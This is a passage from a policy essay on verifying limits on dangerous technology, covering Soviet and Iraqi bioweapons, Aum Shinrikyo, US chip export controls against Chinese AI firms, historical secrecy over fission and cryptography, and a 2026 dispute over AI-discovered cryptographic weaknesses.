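British and American experts first visited Biopreparat in January 1991 and left more suspicious. In 1992 a second defector, Kanatjan Alibekov, later known as Ken Alibek, reached the United States. He had been a deputy director of Biopreparat and knew far more about the programme than Pasechnik did. Defectors can be wrong or exaggerate, and historians still disagree about some of Alibek's claims. Smithson accepts that the Soviet Union assigned biological weapons to its long-range missiles, while Leitenberg found no evidence that it ever had a biological warhead for them. But Western visits to former production sites confirmed that the programme had been enormous.

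The official admission also came in 1992. Boris Yeltsin, the new Russian president, had been Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak and believed that the KGB and the army had lied to him about it. In February he privately told President George Bush that the American accusations were true, and he later said so in public. That September Russia agreed to open its military biological sites to American and British visitors, but its negotiators dragged out the talks on arranging the visits until all three countries gave up in 1996. The three main military laboratories were still closed when Leitenberg wrote in 2014, and Russian officials have gone back to denying that there was ever an offensive programme. Western governments had more success at the Biopreparat and agricultural sites, where American and European aid for conversion to civilian work also got outsiders inside.

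Carus (2014), in *Book Review*, calls the Soviet programme possibly the most serious arms control failure of the Cold War. It is strong evidence for the premise that no agency could detect every project, since it was bigger than most legal industries in its field and stayed hidden for well over a decade. But the treaty had no inspection agency, so the case can't show whether one would have failed.

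Iraq, which also had a secret biological programme, gives some idea of what inspections can achieve. The programme had about 500 people, and after the Gulf War United Nations inspectors had to find it among ordinary laboratories and vaccine plants. They did so partly by comparing what Iraq had imported with what its hospitals could plausibly have used, and in 1995 Iraq admitted to having made biological weapons. Smithson thinks this disproves the common view that biological inspections can't work. It shows that they can work when inspectors have unusual powers over a defeated country. Even so, Davis wrote in 1999 that the inspectors still did not know the programme's full extent.

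### Chemical inspectors and the talks of 2001

Governments did agree to inspections for chemical weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires members to declare their stocks and relevant factories, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons inspects them. By July 2023, members had destroyed all the stocks they had declared, about 72,000 tonnes, while inspectors checked the work.

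The treaty also lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory. The accused state has no right to refuse, and the organisation's council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote. No government has ever demanded one, even against Syria. An accuser might have to reveal how it got its information, and if the inspectors arrived too late and found nothing, the visit would appear to clear the suspect. The accused state might also demand an inspection in return. The threat of inspection may have deterred some cheating, but nobody can tell whether it has.

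In 1995 members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a similar system. By 2001 their draft included compulsory declarations of the most relevant sites, visits to a random selection of them, and investigations of suspected violations. On 25 July the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected it. The *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) explains why a method that suits chemistry would fail in biology. The ingredients of chemical weapons are toxic and corrosive, and for economic reasons industry makes them in a limited number of recognisable plants. Inspectors can list and visit them all, and any unlisted plant is suspicious. But almost any biological facility of some size could be diverted to weapons work. Mahley estimated that the United States alone had thousands, if not tens of thousands, of relevant sites, and said the number kept changing.

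An agency could therefore visit only a sample of a sample, mostly in open countries with large industries and little interest in cheating. Mahley thought the visits would expose trade secrets and American defences against biological attack, and have "almost no chance of discovering anything useful" at a site used for banned work. This is another case of the transparency-security trade-off, here involving companies' secrets as well as the state's.

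The draft's supporters wanted to make governments less confident that they could hide a programme, a more modest aim than catching every violator. The Soviet case gives their argument some support, since Zilinskas counts the high probability of secrecy among the six reasons for the 1971 decision. A small risk of exposure might have strengthened the position of the generals who already doubted that the weapons were worth having, but it might also have led Moscow to refuse to sign.

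Whitehair and Brugger's *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* quotes an official who said the United States was the only country at the talks that did not support the draft. Elisa Harris, a former Clinton adviser, said the previous administration would have embraced it. Countries disagreed on other points too, though, and some demanded that an agreement end separate export controls. Most delegations saw no point in continuing without the Americans. In December the United States proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the Arms Control Association reports that no other country agreed.

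### Aum Shinrikyo

Public know-how is also available to private groups, which treaties between states do not bind. Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese religious sect whose leader, Shoko Asahara, preached that the world was about to end. By the early 1990s it had thousands of followers, including graduates in chemistry, physics and medicine, and at least hundreds of millions of dollars. It owned laboratories, and its members could read the open scientific literature. Between 1990 and 1995 the sect tried several times to spread disease in and around Tokyo, but as far as anyone knows it killed no one that way.

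The sect had more success with chemical weapons. It built an expensive factory to make the nerve agent sarin in bulk. The factory never worked as planned, but members made smaller amounts and used them to kill eight people in Matsumoto in 1994 and more than a dozen on the Tokyo underground in March 1995. They also injured thousands. The police had found chemical traces near the sect's main compound months before the underground attack, but did not raid the compound until afterwards.

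The biological failures are good evidence that degrees, money and a library are not enough. They fit the argument that tacit knowledge matters, and so does Carus's remark that microorganisms are less tractable than atoms, because living things change in ways their handlers don't expect. But Aum was also hasty and badly managed, and it gave important work to people with little relevant experience. A more patient group might have succeeded. Iraq, with a few hundred people and a government to buy what they needed, got much further in a few years. Lack of skill therefore probably keeps many small groups from making biological weapons, but it has not stopped determined states. (AI companies now test whether their models could supply the help that a group like Aum lacked.)

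### Where AI resembles biology

Like biology, AI is hard to inspect because its methods are largely public and the same system can serve a hospital or an army. Lamberth and Scharre, writing about military AI, add that inspectors can't see a machine's software from the outside, and that a state could change it after the inspection. They think attempts to stop AI from spreading are unlikely to succeed, but they list restrictions on computing hardware among the ways to verify a narrower agreement.

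Hardware is also where AI least resembles biology. Few data centres train frontier models, and their power supplies and cooling equipment make them hard to disguise. An inspectorate could list them, and any unlisted one would be suspicious. By Mahley's test, frontier AI is closer to the chemical industry than to biology. It would become more like biology if better algorithms let developers do the same work in small, ordinary data centres.

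Inspectors would need more than a list of buildings, because a site can do both legitimate and secret work, as many of Biopreparat's plants did. A data centre that serves millions of customers could give some of its chips to a forbidden project, so inspectors would need some way to tell how the chips were being used. They might also learn about secret work from the staff. The Soviet Union used closed cities and secret police to keep its scientists silent, but the secret still got out when one of them left. Employees of AI companies in open countries can talk to a journalist or move to a rival, but a state that put its AI researchers under Soviet conditions might keep them quiet for years.

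## Chinese AI companies under American chip export controls

Frontier AI, unlike biological weapons, depends on a scarce input, advanced chips, and since October 2022 the United States has tried to keep the best of them from China. Chinese AI companies have skilled researchers, published methods, money and government support. They have stayed in the race to build frontier models, usually a few months behind. If chips were as hard to get as enriched uranium, the companies should have dropped out, but losing the chips should hardly have mattered if know-how were enough.

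### How the know-how spread

In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the network design that nearly all language models still use. Leading companies kept describing their work in detail for several years. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, its training data and the compute used to train it. The company's 2023 report on GPT-4 left all of that out, for reasons of competition and safety. Other American companies now withhold similar details about their best models, and in 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was delaying some AI papers by six months.

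Secrecy hasn't delayed competitors much. In September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of o1, the first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering, and did not explain how it had trained it. The secret was valuable. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calculates that the best models have since gained 14 points a year on its index of ability, while models without such reasoning have gained only 6. Four months after o1 appeared, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well at mathematics and programming, and published both its method and the model's weights. DeepSeek had given the model problems whose answers a computer could check, and reinforced the attempts that succeeded.

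Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can study, adapt and build on it, and the best ones now come from China. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) reports that many American start-ups use Chinese models such as Kimi, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University before returning to China.

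Yang is not typical. Sheehan and Zhuang tracked 100 leading Chinese researchers who were working in the United States in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still there and ten were in China. China has gained more from researchers who never left, according to samples of authors at NeurIPS, one of the most selective AI conferences. In 2019, 59 per cent of the sampled authors worked at American institutions and 11 per cent at Chinese ones. By 2022 the figures were 42 and 28 per cent. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* cites an analysis by The Economist that found about 37 per cent of authors were based in China in 2025, and half had begun their careers there. Nine of the ten universities that had taught the most authors as undergraduates were Chinese.

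DeepSeek shows the same pattern. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) traces the careers of people credited on the company's first five papers. Of the 201 whose affiliations could be found, 111 had studied and worked only in China. Another 49 had spent time at an American institution, 31 of them for only one year. An update from the Hoover Institution (2026) covers seven papers and finds a similar share, 145 of 271. But of the 31 people who worked on every paper, only ten are known to have spent their whole careers in China, so experience abroad may matter more in the core team than in the wider company.

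These percentages are approximate because Zegart and Johnston used an automated catalogue of research papers, which can confuse people who share a name. The catalogue places some DeepSeek authors at a children's hospital in Boston and at a drug company, which suggests that it sometimes makes this mistake. Even a fairly large error would not change the conclusion that China can train most of the people a leading laboratory needs.

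The first premise of the case against control, that AI know-how is public and widely taught, therefore holds up well for China. Researchers who change jobs can also bring knowledge that papers leave out. KrASIA gives the example of Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI for the Chinese company Tencent. By the 2020s the United States could no longer keep China from learning how to build large models, so American policy had to work mainly through chips.

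### Why chips are the scarce input

Nvidia designs most of the chips that train frontier models. AMD sells a smaller number, and Google designs its own. All three rely on TSMC to make them. The chips also need stacks of very fast memory, which come almost entirely from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

TSMC in turn depends on ASML, whose most advanced machines produce extreme ultraviolet light by firing a laser at droplets of tin. This light prints patterns too fine for older machines to print in one step. No other company sells such machines, and the Dutch government has never let ASML export one to China. Japanese and American companies make much of the other chipmaking equipment. The United States has worked with the Netherlands and Japan since 2022 to restrict what China can buy, according to the American Action Forum, a Washington think tank.

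China has its own chip designer, Huawei, and its own manufacturer, SMIC. Without ASML's best machines, SMIC has to print the finest layers in several passes, which takes longer and spoils more chips. American officials estimated that Huawei could make no more than about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025.

In one respect, chips are a tighter bottleneck than enriched uranium. Pakistan and North Korea enriched uranium despite being poor, but no country, including the United States, can make the best AI chips by itself. American law also covers chips that foreign factories make with American technology. However, chips are ordinary goods that companies buy by the hundred thousand, and customers can use them from another continent.

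### From the first controls to the rule on rented chips

The controls have changed almost every year:

- **October 2022.** The Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell China advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of its H100 that did calculations as fast but exchanged data with other chips more slowly.
- **October 2023.** The department extended the controls to the H800. Nvidia then designed a much weaker chip, the H20, for Chinese customers.
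- **December 2024.** According to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, the department blacklisted another 140 companies and organisations, and gave exemptions to countries such as Japan and the Netherlands that had adopted matching controls.
- **January 2025.** President Biden's administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips and some model weights. President Trump's administration announced in May that it would not enforce it.
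- **January 2026.** The Trump administration began considering applications to sell China the H200, a stronger chip than the H20. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* lists the conditions, which included a 25 per cent tariff, testing by a third party and a cap on volume.
- **November 2026.** The department restricted the renting of chips to Chinese companies through data centres abroad.

Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) points out that in a single month Washington reopened H200 sales while Congress moved to restrict rented chips, which left US goals unclear. A company deciding whether to depend on Nvidia or Huawei would have struggled to predict which chips it could buy two years later.

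Renting chips abroad had been the largest legal gap in the export controls. A Chinese company could not import the best chips, but it could pay a data centre in Malaysia or Indonesia to run them. Introl's *Remote Access Security Act* reports that INF Tech, a Chinese company, rented about 2,300 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips this way. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls at the Commerce Department, said its November rule was meant to stop such arrangements from circumventing the limits on shipments (BIS, 2026).

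The rule took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips, anywhere in the world, to a data centre that the supplier knows will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China or a few other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". One H100 scores about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, which should stop operators from splitting up a large cluster to stay below the threshold. Data centres already above it have 90 days to get a licence. Officials also fear that buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand will pass chips on, so the rule requires licences for chips going to those countries, with an exception for American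 companies.

The Remote Access Security Act would give the policy a firmer legal basis. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) explains that it would redefine an export to include remote access. Companies that rent out compute from data centres in the United States or abroad would then have to check who their customers are, and could face criminal penalties if they didn't.

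Chips have also reached China through smuggling. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024 (its middle estimate was 140,000). That range is too wide for anyone to be confident of the effect. The middle estimate is similar to the number of chips Huawei could make in 2025, and would be enough for dozens of clusters the size of the one that trained DeepSeek's best-known model.

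### DeepSeek's results of January 2025

DeepSeek built R1 on top of V3, a general-purpose model released a few weeks earlier. When investors noticed how good the two models were, they doubted that AI developers would keep needing so many chips, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day.

DeepSeek estimated that training V3 cost $5.576 million, assuming a price of $2 per hour for each H800 chip. That equals about 2.79 million chip-hours, or eight weeks on the 2,048 chips it used. Part of the saving came from V3's design. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for each fragment of text, so each step takes far less calculation than if it used them all. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with shorter, less precise numbers.

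Gregory Allen, a technology policy researcher, told a committee of Congress that DeepSeek's widely reported training cost covered only the last, successful run, not the hundreds of experiments that had taught the company how to do it. Zegart and Johnston cite experts who put the actual computing cost closer to half a billion dollars. The difference matters for controlling AI development because copying a known method takes far fewer chips than discovering it.

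DeepSeek's R1 showed that the controls had not kept China away from the frontier, but it is weaker evidence that chips don't matter. DeepSeek trained V3, the model R1 was built on, using chips that were legal to import until October 2023 and did calculations as fast as the H100. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

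Based on the same figures, a data centre with 760 H100s, just within the limit of the November 2026 rule, could repeat V3's final run in about five months. The rule therefore can't prevent Chinese companies from renting enough compute for a model that shocked investors in January 2025. It could prevent them from renting enough for the much larger models they now want to build, if suppliers obey it.

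### How far behind the Chinese models are

When people say that China is seven months behind, they usually mean its best model is about as good as the best American one was seven months earlier. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes this backward-looking gap from the time China would need to reach today's frontier. Estimating that time requires a forecast, because it depends on future chips and methods. Even the backward-looking gap fluctuates, because each company releases a new model only every few months.

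Several groups have measured how far Chinese models lag behind American ones. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an American government body that tests models, found that DeepSeek's V4 was about eight months behind across five fields, including software engineering and mathematics (CAISI, 2026). A later CAISI (2026) assessment put GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.AI, at about the level of an American model released six months earlier. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports that the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured a smaller gap for hacking tasks.

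| Source | Models compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 6 months |
| AISI, in Clark | Two Chinese open-weight models on narrow hacking tasks, 2026 | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |

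Some people think the gap has closed altogether. In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that on Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, K3 ranked above the best American models for building web pages and tied with one of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, for text in general. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute concluded that China had caught up, according to Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*

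On harder tests, however, K3 did much worse than the best American models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which K3 had to turn 41 known flaws in a web browser's software into working attacks. It never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so in 20 of 41 cases on average. In a simulated attack on a company's network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps and the American models completed 28.5. The assessment covered only hacking, and the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards.

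Similarly, DeepSeek V4 looked about two months behind on the tests DeepSeek chose to report, but eight months behind when CAISI included tests whose questions were not public. A developer can tune a model for a well-known test, deliberately or not, and voters on Arena mostly ask for things that several models can already do. CAISI belongs to one of the competing governments, but it chose its tests before seeing the results, and Epoch AI's average is close to CAISI's figure.

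Gaps in per cent are less informative. Caixin Global (2026) reports a 2.7 per cent difference between the top American and Chinese models, citing Stanford University's annual AI Index. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, gives a gap of about 3 per cent in October. Two models can score almost the same on questions that are easy for both but differ greatly in how well they do a day's programming work. All these comparisons also leave out models that companies have built but not released.

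A lag of four to eight months matters little in a market where Moonshot can win customers by charging less, but it could matter a great deal in the intelligence explosion that Shulman and Armstrong described.

### How long a shortage of compute delays a rival

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute, by improving the network's design, choosing better training data and wasting fewer calculations. A rival with few chips can therefore wait until the compute it already has is enough to train such a model.

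Suppose the leader has just enough compute to train a certain model today, its rival has a tenth as much, and the compute needed falls threefold every year. After *t* years, the model needs 1/3^*t* of the original amount. The rival can train it when 3^*t* reaches 10:

*t* = log 10 / log 3 ≈ 2.1 years

Threefold a year is close to the best-known measured rate. Anson Ho and colleagues compared language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold reduction each year. Their range was five to 14 months. Amodei guessed in January 2025 that the rate had risen to about fourfold a year. The next table uses these figures for a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute. The last column assumes that both sides double their compute every year.

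| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Delay if the rival's compute stays the same | Delay if both sides' compute doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold (halving every 14 months) | 47 months | 21 months |
| 2.8-fold (halving every 8 months) | 27 months | 16 months |
| 4-fold (Amodei's guess) | 20 months | 13 months |
| 5.3-fold (halving every 5 months) | 17 months | 12 months |

At the measured rate of 2.8, the delay is a little over two years if the rival gets no more chips, and 16 months if its supply grows. Either delay would give Amodei the extra year or two he wants but would not stop a project permanently.

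The actual lag of about seven months is much shorter than any of these. By the same formula, at 2.8-fold a year, a rival would lag by seven months if it had a little over half the leader's compute, or about 36 per cent of it if both sides' compute doubles yearly. Chinese companies have in effect performed as if their share of their American rivals' compute was in that range. They may really have had that much for their largest training runs, counting rented chips, smuggled chips and those they bought before the controls tightened. They may also have used their compute better.

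Chinese companies may also have saved work through distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers. This can save much of the compute needed to work out how to produce such answers. CTV News reports that American officials accused Moonshot of distilling K3 from Anthropic's Fable 5 and opened an inquiry into how Chinese companies get their chips. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, China's Ministry of Commerce denies that Chinese companies distilled American models and adds that distillation is common in both countries. If the accusation is right, the formula underestimates what a follower can do with few chips, but only while the follower can query the leader's models. It would be harder for the follower to use distillation to overtake the leader.

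### Whether the controls slow China or help its chip industry

By November 2026, Chinese AI development showed signs of slowing. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed people who say that Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases and expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, that month. Better defences against distillation had already delayed the model, and the new rule could push its release into 2027. Data centres in Asia were looking for American customers to replace their Chinese ones.

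If Moonshot took twice as long between releases but each new model came as close to the frontier as before, its latest model would be six months old on average instead of three, so its average lag would grow by about three months rather than double. This is consistent with *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026), which forecasts a gap of up to nine months. The forecast may prove wrong, since Chinese companies have adapted before. In the week after the rule took effect, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that the company considers as good as models three or four times its size.

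Critics accept that the controls cause delays but think they also push China to make its own chips. In November 2025 Beijing ordered all state-funded data centres to stop buying and using foreign AI chips, according to FDD (2025), a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on China. The order gives Huawei and its competitors customers who cannot choose Nvidia. Horowitz and Kahn had expected something like this. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) lists the belief that controls will hold back Chinese chip production among the assumptions that could undermine American policy.

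China wanted to make its own chips long before the controls began in 2022, and had spent heavily on this since the mid-2010s. The controls probably strengthened that effort by giving private companies a reason to buy Chinese chips they would otherwise have considered too slow. But they also restrict China's access to the machines it needs to make chips. Selling China more chips while denying it the machines might keep it dependent on American chips for longest, and Washington adopted roughly this policy in January 2026 when it allowed sales of the H200. This policy would also give Chinese companies more compute immediately. A government that expects AGI within a few years should care most about that immediate compute, while Chinese chip factories should be a greater concern if it expects AGI in twenty years.

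The shortage of chips also pushes companies to find more efficient methods, which can help both sides. DeepSeek published most of its methods, so American companies could use them on far more chips. Zegart and Johnston conclude that controls may slow China but will not stop it, because it has the skilled people it needs. The record since 2022 supports their conclusion.

China never agreed to the controls, which is another drawback of using them to prevent a race. In Armstrong and colleagues' racing model, a follower's anger can cancel the safety that the leader gains from a wider lead. Analysts told CTV News that the threats of sanctions could undo efforts to start a dialogue on AI safety. The dispute over chips was still unresolved when Trump and Xi met on 19 November, the day the rule took effect (Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

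The controls may also make an agreement harder to verify by pushing China to make its own advanced chips. As long as nearly all such chips come from TSMC, an agency could count them at the factory without much help from China. If Chinese factories learn to make enough of them, the agency would have to count chips there too, and it would need Beijing's permission to send inspectors.

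## Attempts to restrict research: cryptography and AI

American export controls keep chips from Chinese companies, but researchers in China can still look for methods that need fewer chips. An agreement that covered only chips would have the same gap. To close it, governments would have to restrict research itself. The United States has some experience of doing this, first with nuclear physics and later with cryptography, the science of making and breaking codes.

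### The fission papers

Leo Szilard's campaign for silence about fission failed in 1939, when Joliot-Curie's team published its measurements, but it began to succeed a year later. Szilard and Fermi were then at Columbia University, planning a reactor. Their reactor needed a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing too many, and Fermi found that very pure graphite would work. Szilard asked him not to publish this, and Fermi reluctantly agreed.

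That June two physicists at Berkeley published their discovery of element 93, which forms as uranium turns into plutonium, and British scientists protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, persuaded the editors of American journals to send papers on fission to a committee before printing them. If the committee thought a paper might help Germany, it asked the author to delay publication. Journals received the papers announcing plutonium in 1941 but did not publish them until 1946.

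In January 1941, Walther Bothe measured graphite in Heidelberg and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons to serve as a moderator, probably because his samples were impure. Fermi's figure would have shown him that something was wrong. The Germans chose heavy water instead. Their only large source was a plant in Norway, which saboteurs damaged in February 1943 and American bombers attacked that November. Germany never built a reactor that could sustain a chain reaction.

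The missing papers may only partly explain why Germany didn't build a bomb. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, worked out that impurities could explain Bothe's result, and army officials apparently decided that purifying graphite would cost more than getting heavy water. Germany also stopped giving the bomb priority in 1942 because of the effort it would take. At most, withholding the papers denied the Germans an easier route to a reactor, and through it to plutonium.

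The physicists' secrecy worked because the circumstances were unusual. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and their papers went through a handful of journals. Nearly everyone involved was afraid of Germany, and several had fled from fascism. Authors lost little by delaying publication, since the journals recorded when each paper arrived and could later establish who had been first. Nobody had a product to sell. The physicists ran the system themselves, so it hardly needed enforcement. They were also hiding careful measurements, which a rival could repeat but might get wrong.

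In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist, looked in American journals for responses to his own work on fission and noticed that the leading researchers had stopped publishing on the subject. He guessed that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin.

### American controls on cryptography

Until the 1970s the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had a near-monopoly on advanced cryptography in the United States. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way for two strangers to communicate secretly without first exchanging a key. The next year three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) designed a practical system, RSA, whose security depends on how hard it is to factor very large numbers.

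In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, warning that its members might be breaking the law by publishing cryptography research, because American export rules classed encryption as a munition and covered technical information about it. Reporters discovered that Meyer worked for the NSA, which denied prompting the letter. At a conference that October, Hellman presented his students' papers himself, because Stanford's lawyers thought the university could defend a professor more easily than a student. The MIT group paused mailing copies of its paper for some months. The government prosecuted nobody, and in 1978 its lawyers advised that using the export rules to stop scientists from publishing their ideas would be unconstitutional.

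The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then tried persuasion. In 1981, a committee of academics and officials recommended a plan under which researchers could send the agency their papers before publication. The agency could ask for changes, but researchers were free to refuse. Some took part for several years. The arrangement resembled Breit's committee, but cryptographers did not share the NSA's fears as the physicists had shared Szilard's. Many thought people and businesses needed strong codes, including for protection against governments.

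In the 1990s the dispute moved to software. American companies could generally export encryption only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and in 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke one in eight days by trying values on borrowed computers. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, had released a much stronger program, Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), for free in 1991. Other people put it on the internet, and it soon spread abroad. Federal investigators spent about three years investigating whether Zimmermann had illegally exported a munition, and dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. By then MIT Press had printed the program's code as a book, which anyone could legally send overseas.

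Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued the government after officials told him that he needed a licence to publish an encryption program he had written. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that computer code is speech, which the American constitution protects, and an appeal panel agreed by two votes to one in May 1999. The appeal court then withdrew that ruling so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government changed the rules before the rehearing. From January 2000 companies could sell most encryption products abroad after a technical review, and people could publish code online if they notified the government. The courts had influenced that decision, and so had American companies, which were losing sales to foreign competitors that offered stronger encryption.

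The controls did not stop know-how from spreading, although they probably delayed strong encryption in ordinary products for much of the 1990s. They also did some lasting damage. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still supported the weak encryption designed for export and that attackers could trick browsers into using it.

Compared with reactor physics, cryptography needed almost no equipment, and a mathematician who had an idea could check it with pencil and paper. Even complete secrecy delayed others by only a few years. Clifford Cocks of the British code-breaking agency GCHQ invented a version of RSA in 1973. GCHQ kept it secret until 1997, but the MIT group found the method independently in 1977.

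### The NSA and the AI companies in December 2026

AI has reopened the dispute. In July 2026 Anthropic researchers openly published two attacks that they had found with the company's model Claude Mythos Preview. Neither affected systems in use, but Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that one significantly weakened a new method of signing digital documents, and the other improved on known attacks against a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind.

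The companies have treated their later findings differently. On 2 December the NSA and two other American bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in use, but the three bodies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The next day *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the newspaper's unnamed sources said that the agency had made the request weeks earlier and wanted a small team to do any further work in close coordination with it. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also reports that the Trump administration asked for a pause, partly because intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work. VandeHei could not establish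 whether every company had complied. On 8 December, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reported that the agency disputed these accounts.

At least one company restricted its own research. The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reports that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems whose solutions might break cryptography.

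In a joint statement of 5 December, published by Anthropic (2026), the two companies said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or exactly when they had made the discoveries, but they announced no pause. The weaknesses don't affect the main American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers, and both companies plan to move their own systems to it by the middle of 2027.

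The companies also cited Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer at MIT who has won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, accepts that researchers should be careful about disclosing a weakness that threatens systems in use. But she objects to slowing the research. People trust a code because experts have tried for years to break it and failed, and nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few AI laboratories. (Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though her argument doesn't depend on that.)

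Her point about containment looks strong, since two companies found weaknesses separately within months. However, even a short pause could be useful. Chinese models have usually been four to eight months behind American ones. If the same gap applies to codebreaking, a Chinese company might find these weaknesses during 2027, when the two American companies expect to have protected themselves but many banks and government offices may not have. Stolen research could bring that date forward. Secrecy can therefore give engineers time to make a repair they already understand, whereas a pause in work towards AGI would have to give researchers time to find safety methods that are still unknown.

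### Why limits on chips would not be enough

The most detailed study of how governments might check compliance with limits on AI research is *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026). It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley group that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. The paper starts from a draft treaty that would control chips as well as research. If an agreement limited only compute, AI would still improve through better algorithms and data.

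If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, and a model with that ability takes 10^25 FLOP to train today, a model with the same ability would take about 4 × 10^22 FLOP in five years, roughly 240 times less.

Restricting compute would slow the search for better algorithms only if that search itself needed a lot of compute. Scher's colleague Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 innovations used to train two leading open-weight families, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each, Barnett estimated from the original paper how much compute its experiments used and how powerful the hardware was. About half of the innovations would still have been possible if researchers had been limited to eight H100s, and about half if they had been limited to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. Scher puts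 GPT-2's training compute at about 10^21 FLOP.

An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second at its peak, but in real training it might manage 4 × 10^14. At that rate eight of them would need about four days:

8 × 4 × 10^14 = 3.2 × 10^15 FLOP per second

10^21 / (3.2 × 10^15) ≈ 312,500 seconds ≈ 3.6 days

At the same rate, eight H100s could repeat the experiments behind some well-known innovations even faster:

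| Innovation | What it does | FLOP used in the experiments | Time on eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (2016) | Splits text into fragments that a model can process | 9 × 10^18 | 47 minutes |
| Transformer (2017) | Provides the basic design of nearly all language models | 4 × 10^19 | 3.5 hours |
| RMSNorm (2019) | Keeps the numbers inside a network within a steady range | 1.4 × 10^20 | 12 hours |
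| FlashAttention (2022) | Speeds up the step that relates parts of a text to each other | 6.2 × 10^20 | 54 hours |

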